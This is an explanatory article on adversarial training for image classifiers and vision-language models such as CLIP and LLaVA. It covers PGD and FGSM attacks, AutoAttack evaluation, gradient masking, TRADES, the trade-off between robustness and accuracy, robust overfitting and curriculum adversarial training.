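# Curriculum and robust-optimisation adversarial training: from single-modality networks to vision-language models

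## What are adversarial training and vision-language models?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, malicious changes in its input. An algorithm searches for changes that cause mistakes, and the network then learns from the altered inputs paired with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which are single-modality networks because they take only one kind of input, and which pick one answer from a fixed list. Vision-language models relate images to text. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, scores how well a sentence fits a picture, and larger systems built on it answer questions about pictures in ordinary prose. All of these models are easy to fool, and researchers have extended adversarial training to vision-language models, sometimes with a curriculum that moves from weak attacks to strong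 ones.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the field's standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which is too little for a person to notice. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, classified the altered copy as a gibbon.

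Goodfellow and colleagues explained that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change inside a network. Suppose one unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the products. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, an attacker can raise the total by εmn by increasing every input with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every input with a negative weight by ε. The increase grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the total mostly cancel out.

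The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Image files store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write the budget as a multiple of 1/255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every value in the image can change by that much at once. The perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. Other limits exist, such as the ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall length of δ, but all of them only roughly approximate whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change some values by many times 8/255, though nobody would notice the difference.

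The budget is part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a different network and hope they also fool the target. The usual reason for testing in the white-box setting is to learn how a model performs in the worst case (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*).

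Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. A robust accuracy figure means very little unless the attack and budget are reported with it.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack that matters most for what follows is PGD (projected gradient descent). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool both for attacking networks and for training them. Its update rule is

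$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. The rule uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often starting from a random point within the budget.

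In a toy example, an image has two pixels with values 100 and 150, the budget is 8 and the step size is 5. The classifier computes a score s = (second pixel − first pixel − 37) / 10 and outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The correct label is "cat", and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as s falls. At the starting values, the gradient of the loss is about +0.021 for the first pixel and −0.021 for the second, so raising the first pixel and lowering the second increases the loss.

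| | First pixel | Second pixel | Score s | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.24 | cat |
| After step 1 | 105 | 145 | 0.3 | 0.55 | cat |
| Step 2, before projection | 110 | 140 | −0.7 | 1.10 | dog |
| Step 2, after projection | 108 | 142 | −0.3 | 0.85 | dog |

The second step exceeds the limit because 110 is ten levels from the original 100, so the projection brings the value back to 108. The image is still on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attack has succeeded.

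In this toy example, a single step of 8 would have reached the same point, because the signs of the gradient never change. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it is exact for linear models like this one. A deep network is nonlinear, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one three levels away. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

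Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop and trains the network to lower the loss that the attack has raised. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with one-step attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. As a control, they also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, and these still misclassified 86% to 90%. The improvement therefore came from training on changes that cause errors. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack can produce a much higher error rate in such a network.

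### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against several white-box attacks at a budget of 8. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the tested attack missed.

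Running PGD for more steps does not guarantee a reliable result either. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons PGD overstates robustness. The first is its fixed step size, with which the loss soon stops rising and extra steps are wasted. The second is that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends on the scale of the network's raw scores. If a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and two other classes 6 and 2, the correct class gets a probability of about 98% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD cannot move the input. Croce and Hein found almost this problem in a published CIFAR-10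 model, where nearly all the gradient entries were zero until they divided the scores by a constant.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, so that nobody has to tune it and nobody can tune it badly:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, using cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
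- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks succeed on different images. On one defended model, the best single attack left 20.44% robust accuracy, while the four together left 18.50%. FAB alone failed on every image for that model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. A CIFAR-10 model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, three points below its reported figure, which was a modest drop for this set of models. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the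 strongest possible attack.

The worst cases on the list failed for a different reason. One defence kept 89.48% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% against the version with the scale-free loss. This is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradients an attacker would use but the adversarial examples still exist. It may happen by accident, as with oversized scores, or by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the ICLR conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. Some of the defences first cleaned the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. The attack on these ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if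 it had left the image unchanged. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the paper's attacks.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that still serve as a checklist. A defence is suspect if a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass every item and still score well only because it masks gradients. Passing the checklist is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and robust accuracy measured with only a few steps of PGD deserves some suspicion.

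### CLIP

A conventional classifier ends in a layer with one output per class, but CLIP instead uses two networks to compare images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP rescales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

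Training works on batches of N matching pairs. CLIP computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Writing cᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and text j, the contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

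The left-hand term measures how well the model picks out the text that belongs to image i from the N texts, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to text i from the N images. Lowering the loss pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of wrong pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, so each batch contained over a billion wrong pairings. Each training step therefore resembles a classification problem with 32,768 classes, one example of each, and a new set of classes every time.

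The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar scores. Cosine similarities lie in a narrow range, and dividing them by a small τ spreads them out. CLIP learns τ along with its weights. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training was otherwise unstable.

Once trained, CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes it was not specifically trained to recognise. The user writes one sentence per class, CLIP encodes the sentences, and the prediction is the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. For example, a photograph of a dog might have cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.19 (invented numbers) with the sentences "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a wolf." and "A photo of a truck." With a multiplier of 100, the scores are 26, 24 and 19, and the softmax, which turns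 scores into probabilities, gives 88%, 12% and under 0.1%. With no multiplier, the probabilities would be 34%, 34% and 32%. The temperature, which sets the multiplier, affects how confident the prediction looks but not which class is predicted. In this example, a shift of little more than 0.02 in the similarities is enough to change the prediction from dog to wolf.

With this procedure, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy depends on the wording of the text, in part because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the crane used in construction and another for the bird. Placing each class name in the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. The text encoder in effect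 produces the weights of the classifier's final layer, so changing the sentences changes the classifier while the image encoder stays the same.

CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, and from 83.9% to 0.7% on Food101. The attack uses the same update rule as an attack on a classifier, with the similarities divided by τ replacing the classifier's scores.

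### From CLIP to models that answer in text

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that receives image features from a vision encoder, often CLIP's, and answers in text. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple example. The CLIP image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A small trainable component, the projector, converts each vector into the form the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted vectors, called visual tokens, together with the user's question and produces its answer one token at a time.

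*X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the later LLaVA-1.5 turns one picture into 576 visual tokens, and that the projector expands each from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, on captioned images. The second trains the projector and some or all of the language model on instructions paired with good answers. The CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), so the language model receives the picture only as features that CLIP learned for another purpose. A perturbation that distorts those features directly changes the language model's input.

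Adversarial training was designed for classifiers with fixed labels, and vision-language models differ from them in both labels and goals. PGD needs a correct label y and a loss that measures the distance from it, and a ten-class network provides both. For CLIP, the label is a sentence that someone wrote, and it competes with the other sentences on a list. An LVLM has no list. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical adversarial training builds a robust classifier for one set of labels, whereas the goal with CLIP is to add robustness while keeping the ability to handle classes and datasets that were not part of the training. If adversarial training on dog breeds moves the vectors of satellite photographs, this does not harm a dog classifier, but it does harm CLIP and any LVLM that depends on the same encoder. Which parts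 of the method still work when the labels are sentences and one encoder serves many tasks?

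## How does robust optimisation train a network, and why does clean accuracy fall?

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics that looks for choices that still work in the worst case. Mądry and colleagues used it to write attack and defence as a single problem. Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss on unmodified images small. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the budget allows:

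$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation, in brackets, finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L for an image x with label y. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD approximate its solution. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this maximised loss over the data, written 𝔼.

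The objective does not depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image. In practice, training uses the worst perturbation an attack can find, so this guarantee is reliable only if the attack comes close to the true maximum.

### Alternating attack and update

In each training step, PGD first perturbs every image in a small batch while the weights stay fixed. An optimiser then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the old perturbations were computed for the previous weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven attack steps and one weight update take eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary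 training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than ten times.

Weaker attacks need less computation, but training on them can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 network on one-step FGSM examples. It then correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them instead of resisting them.

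It is not obvious that the weight update is sound even with a strong attack. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it moves when they change, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact (for a pixel budget, it is), the loss must have a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and a single perturbation δ* must attain the maximum. Then

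$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)$$

One can find the worst perturbation δ*, treat it as a constant and differentiate the loss with respect to θ as usual. This works because δ* maximises the loss, so a small shift in δ barely changes it. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 3, the worst δ is 3 and the loss is 4.5. If θ rises to 3.01 and δ stays at 3, the loss becomes 4.53. Searching again for the worst δ gives 4.53005, and the difference shrinks with the square of the change in θ.

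Real networks violate these conditions. ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in the loss, where its gradient is discontinuous, and PGD finds local maxima that may not be global. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. They also argued that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

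Ties between worst perturbations are a further problem. The paper includes a corollary that the worst-case loss falls when the weights move against the gradient at any worst perturbation. Its proof shows only that the loss rises when they move along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls when they move the opposite way. If two perturbations tie and their gradients in a two-weight model are (1, 3) and (1, −3), a small step of −η(1, 3) raises the loss of the second by about 8η, whereas a small step along (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

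The case for the method is mostly empirical. For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would rarely find a much worse perturbation than PGD does, though it doesn't rule out isolated maxima that such searches never reach. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training.

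### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and the score as w·x + b. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst attack is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which moves every input by the full ε and so costs the classifier ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

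$$\text{worst margin} = y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The two-pixel "cat" classifier from the PGD example had weights of −0.1 and 0.1 and a margin of 1.3. With a budget of 8, the worst margin is 1.3 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.3, the same score PGD reached after two steps. Adversarial training of a linear model therefore needs no attack, because the loss can use the worst margin directly.

The formula also shows that, for the same clean margin, a classifier that pools many faint signals is more fragile than one that relies on a single strong signal. For example, two classifiers might both have a margin of 2 on an image, with an attack budget of 0.1. One puts a weight of 2 on a single input whose value is 1, so its worst margin is 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. The other puts a weight of 0.2 on each of 100 inputs whose values are 0.1. Its weights add up to 20, so its worst margin is 2 − 0.1 × 20 =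 0.

### TRADES and distributionally robust optimisation

The objective of Mądry and colleagues doesn't include clean images, so it has no setting for how much they matter. Zhang and colleagues wanted such a setting, and started by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, as measured by twenty steps of PGD, so most of its failures under attack are images that it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

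Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, the loss for one image is

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\right)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which rewards correct answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The right-hand term therefore penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget. This term doesn't use the label, so it is zero even when the network classifies a cat as a dog, provided the output probabilities stay the same under every allowed perturbation.

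Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed copy. The clean loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and the divergence between the two outputs is about 0.31. The total loss is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6, where nearly all of it comes from the divergence. A high β therefore makes training favour stable outputs over confidence on clean images.

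The attack in TRADES also searches for the largest change in the network's output, whereas the usual attack searches for the highest loss on the label. It starts from a tiny random displacement because the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is at its minimum of zero at the original image, where the gradient is also zero and PGD could not move.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight, which they wrote as 1/λ, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255:

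| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robustness. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robustness by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

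Distributionally robust optimisation changes the constraint on the attacker. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lets the attacker shift the whole data distribution within a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far examples move on average but not how far any one moves. It then replaces this hard limit with a penalty, so the attacker maximises the loss minus γ times a measure of the movement, typically the squared distance. If the loss on an image rises by g for each unit of movement, the best move has length g/(2γ). With γ = 10, an image with g = 4 moves by 0.2 and one with g = 1 moves by 0.05, whereas a fixed ball would let both move equally far. If the loss is smooth and γ is large, the penalty bends downwards faster than the loss can bend upwards. The attacker's problem then has a single peak that gradient ascent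 can find, which makes a proof possible. But a large γ also keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantee covers only moderate robustness.

### Does the data force the trade-off?

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that of a narrower version from 92.7% to 79.4%. Extra capacity evidently reduced the drop without eliminating it. Presumably it helps because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates them.

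Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST. One might expect this gain, since adversarial examples are extra, harder training data. But as they added images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They argued that this loss may be inevitable, and proved that it is for an artificial dataset they built.

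Each example in the dataset has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If η = 0.04, one weak feature alone predicts the label 51.6% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is centred four standard deviations from zero on the correct side and predicts the label 99.997% of the time.

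An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.08, per feature cannot flip the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but can move every weak feature's mean from 0.04 to −0.04. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

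The figure can be checked by counting. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature contradicts the label. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all clean examples must get at least four fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features. The attack makes the other 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right, look like contradictory examples of the opposite class. The classifier again follows the weak features, so it gets at most one fifth of these right, or 19% of all examples. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong class after the attack. The classifier could get any of these right only if some of its 1% of clean errors fell outside the contradictory examples, which would not raise the total.

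In the linear case, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to the average margin, but an attack can subtract 0.08, so adversarial training drops the feature. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9, and an attack can subtract only the same 0.08. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier), ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. More data would not recover the missing four points of clean accuracy, since they come from features that an attacker controls.

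Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which points lie on a line and the label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on clean data, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs are not like this. They found that the classes in real image datasets are separated. If any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in some pixel value, the sets of allowed perturbations around them never overlap, so a classifier can label every image and all its perturbed versions correctly. Yang and colleagues proved that a locally Lipschitz function, one whose output changes only slowly near each image, can be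 both robust and accurate on such data. They attributed the loss of clean accuracy to current training methods, which either fail to make the network's output change slowly enough or generalise poorly from training images to new ones. In their experiments, combining robust training with dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation.

Separation rules out the case with points on a line, where opposite labels touch, but not the case with weak features. In that dataset, two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by several units in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features, and their perturbation sets would meet only if they differed by no more than 0.16 in every feature. Any sample collected would therefore look well separated, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues showed that a robust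 and accurate classifier exists for the images in a benchmark, which is weaker than showing that training can find one that works equally well on unseen images.

Human vision looks like a better argument that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, since small perturbations don't seem to stop people recognising photographs. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this argument. They noted that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. If so, part of a network's clean accuracy depends on features that a robust classifier can't use. Neither side of the debate has shown how large that part is for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

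### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence of the poor generalisation that Yang and colleagues blamed. After a certain point in adversarial training, the robust loss keeps falling on training images but rises on test images, as the network learns to resist attacks on the particular images it has seen. The onset of this overfitting is closely tied to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight updates are at each stage. Ordinary deep networks, by contrast, can usually train until they fit their training set perfectly without doing much worse on the test set.

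The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from before the decline. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD training did as well as the best methods of the time, so much of the apparent progress since 2017 may have come from when training stopped. A comparison between two training methods is hard to interpret unless their stopping points were chosen in the same way, preferably using images outside the test set.

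More training data can also help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so recent methods add synthetic ones made by image generators called diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests up to 50 million synthetic images. It also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

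### The best current results

Researchers usually compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024 and that the most robust models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use *MeanSparse* (2024). This method is added to an already robust network after training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

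| Model | Test set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | CIFAR-10, about 7.9/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training with early stopping by Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *MeanSparse* on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
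| *MeanSparse* on Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

With early stopping alone, plain PGD training matches TRADES, although Rice and colleagues used a network twice as wide. The CIFAR-10 record exceeds the 2017 result by 31 points in robust accuracy and more than 6 points in clean accuracy. Larger networks and more data have improved both, so the trade-off in the table of β values applies to one network and one training set. The ImageNet figures are for half the budget, so they are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures.

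*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a different CIFAR-10 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). That network scored 73.71%, the lower of the two scores.

Clean accuracy still falls. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. Where a published figure existed for the same architecture, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean images for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points for CIFAR-100 at the same budget and 8.5 points for ImageNet at 4/255. These comparisons are imperfect because the published figures come from different training recipes, and some robust models had extra data. The CIFAR-10 record holder is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any architecture, and the ImageNet record holder is 12.2 points less accurate. CoCa,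 which learned from images and text together, is the best ordinary ImageNet model, at 91.0%.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have a ceiling well below 100%. The scaling study fitted curves to results for different network sizes, amounts of data and computing budgets, and found that robust accuracy levels off, so even a far larger network would misclassify some adversarial images. People shown the adversarial images that the study's best network had misclassified also got many of them wrong. Perturbations of 8/255 can therefore change a tiny CIFAR-10 picture so much that its original label no longer fits, and a classifier that gives such a picture a different label has not necessarily made a mistake.

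## Did the first curriculum of attacks work?

PGD training uses a strong attack from the first batch, when the network's weights are still random. Curriculum learning, proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2009, gives a model easy examples first and harder ones later. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that this can speed up convergence and improve accuracy on new data in ordinary training, but that the main challenge is finding a good measure of difficulty. In adversarial training, the number of attack steps is an obvious candidate, since it can make the same photograph an easy or a hard example.

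Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) built a training method on this measure in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*. They reported that it raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 69.27%. Two years later, Rice and colleagues reached only 53% with early stopping. Most of the gain Cai and colleagues reported is probably an artefact of the testing. It appears only when the network also rounds its input, and they describe no attack designed to cope with rounding.

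### Two kinds of overfitting

Cai and colleagues argued that a network trained on strong attacks from the start overfits to them. Their clearest example comes from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After training on ten-step PGD attacks, a DenseNet-161, a standard image classifier, classified 88% of images correctly under the same attack, but 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100.

However, much of this failure came from the choice of stopping point. When Cai and colleagues kept the weights that did best against a range of attacks on validation images, accuracy was between 40% and 50% under every version of PGD with three or more steps.

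On CIFAR-10 they found a different problem, robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues later studied. The worst-case accuracy of a ResNet-50, another standard classifier, soon peaked at about 45% on test images and then fell, while it kept rising on training images. The network had not overfitted to the attack itself. With plain PGD training, it scored 45.78% against attacks of up to seven steps, the maximum used in training, and 45.39% when the test included much longer attacks.

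### The lessons

Lesson 0 of the curriculum uses unmodified images, and lesson *l* uses PGD with *l* steps. After each pass through the training set, the algorithm attacks a separate set of validation images with PGD at every step count from zero to *l*. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of these attacks. When the number of correct images has not risen for ten passes, the algorithm restores the best weights and starts the next lesson. The last lesson has seven steps for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and ten for SVHN, with a budget of 12/255.

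Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, object that the method has no principled way to decide when to make the attack harder. This seems a little harsh, because the validation rule sets the timing automatically. But the rule's threshold of ten passes is arbitrary, and a network can stop improving against an attack without having learned to resist it well.

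The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of an attack's strength. In this version of PGD, a k-step attack starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by ε/k per step. A value therefore reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With seven steps and a budget of 8 levels, one step in the wrong direction leaves the value 5.7 levels from where it started. With the larger steps that Mądry and colleagues used, a value could take one wrong step and still move by the full 8. Longer attacks in the curriculum search more finely but have the same limitation.

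### Forgetting and batch mixing

The basic curriculum had a side effect that Cai and colleagues called catastrophic forgetting. When they trained a ResNet-50 on SVHN, its accuracy under six-step and seven-step PGD was almost 100% after lesson 7, but its accuracy under six-step PGD fell below 10% during lesson 9.

A robust network would have a low worst-case loss and so resist both six-step and nine-step attacks, which have the same budget. The score of almost 100% is also suspicious, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classifies only 95.66% of clean SVHN test images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network showed the same pattern. Most likely, each lesson taught the network to recognise one attack's perturbations, and later lessons overwrote this knowledge. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

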